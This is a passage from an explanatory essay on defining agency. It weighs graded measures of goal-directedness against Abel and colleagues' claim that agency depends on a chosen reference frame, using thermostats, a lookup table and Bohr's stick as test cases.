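These dimensions don't produce a single ranking. The table is faster and more accurate than the finches but copes with far fewer changes, and MacDermott and colleagues give no weights for combining the scores. They note that AlphaGo, the Go program, pursues its goal more coherently than people do but has far fewer options. A single score such as maximum entropy goal-directedness does give a ranking, but it doesn't separate the table from the mouse.

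Treating agency as a matter of degree works well for slow, short-sighted and habitual agents. We can say that the rat adapts slowly in one respect and quickly in others, without having to decide whether it is an agent. This approach helps less with committed agents, because the bound incumbent and the rock in the pipe both score zero for adaptation.

Treating agency as a matter of degree mostly fails to resolve the false positives, because someone who thinks that the room controller has no agency will still object to the claim that it has a little. Some uses of the concept also require a cut-off. For example, an LCDT agent needs labels for which things count as agents.

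### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we choose a reference frame. A frame consists of four choices, one for each of their conditions, and most of these choices have already come up in the disputes about the definition.

The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same question came up with the thermostat and its designers. The second choice is which variables to use when deciding whether the system is the source of its actions. On this point, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who say their results depend on the variables in the model.

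The third choice is what counts as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for ones that help with prediction. The fourth choice is which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The sixteen-entry table and its card led to the same disagreement.

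Abel and colleagues are right that these choices matter, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they also claim. They show that, for many systems, two plausible frames give different answers, but not that every frame is plausible or that the answer varies for every system. One can count Bohr's stick as part of the person, but there is no good reason to include the Moon. A healthy adult who is free to act counts as an agent on almost any sensible choice of boundary, variables and goals, whereas a thermostat does so on only a few.

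Everitt expects something similar for the choice of variables. Merging detailed variables into coarser ones may change the number of agents, but Everitt thinks it usually won't change whether there is any agency at all. This expectation doesn't cover models that leave out the relevant action, such as the one in which Ulysses can only stay at the mast or leave it.

The comparison with physics is also incomplete so far. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and a formula converts one description into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such formula, and they leave the mathematics and the question of how to choose a good frame to later work.

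Frames resolve some of the counterexamples. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts may have drawn different boundaries, in which case both can be right. But the lookup table remains a problem even after everyone agrees to draw the boundary around the device, treat the rules on the card as mechanisms and treat cheese as the goal. It passes the full test in that frame, and many people would still deny that it is an agent. One could add their objection to the frame as a stricter principle about what counts as having a goal, but then the frame would contain a theory of agency, and no counterexample could show that a definition was wrong.
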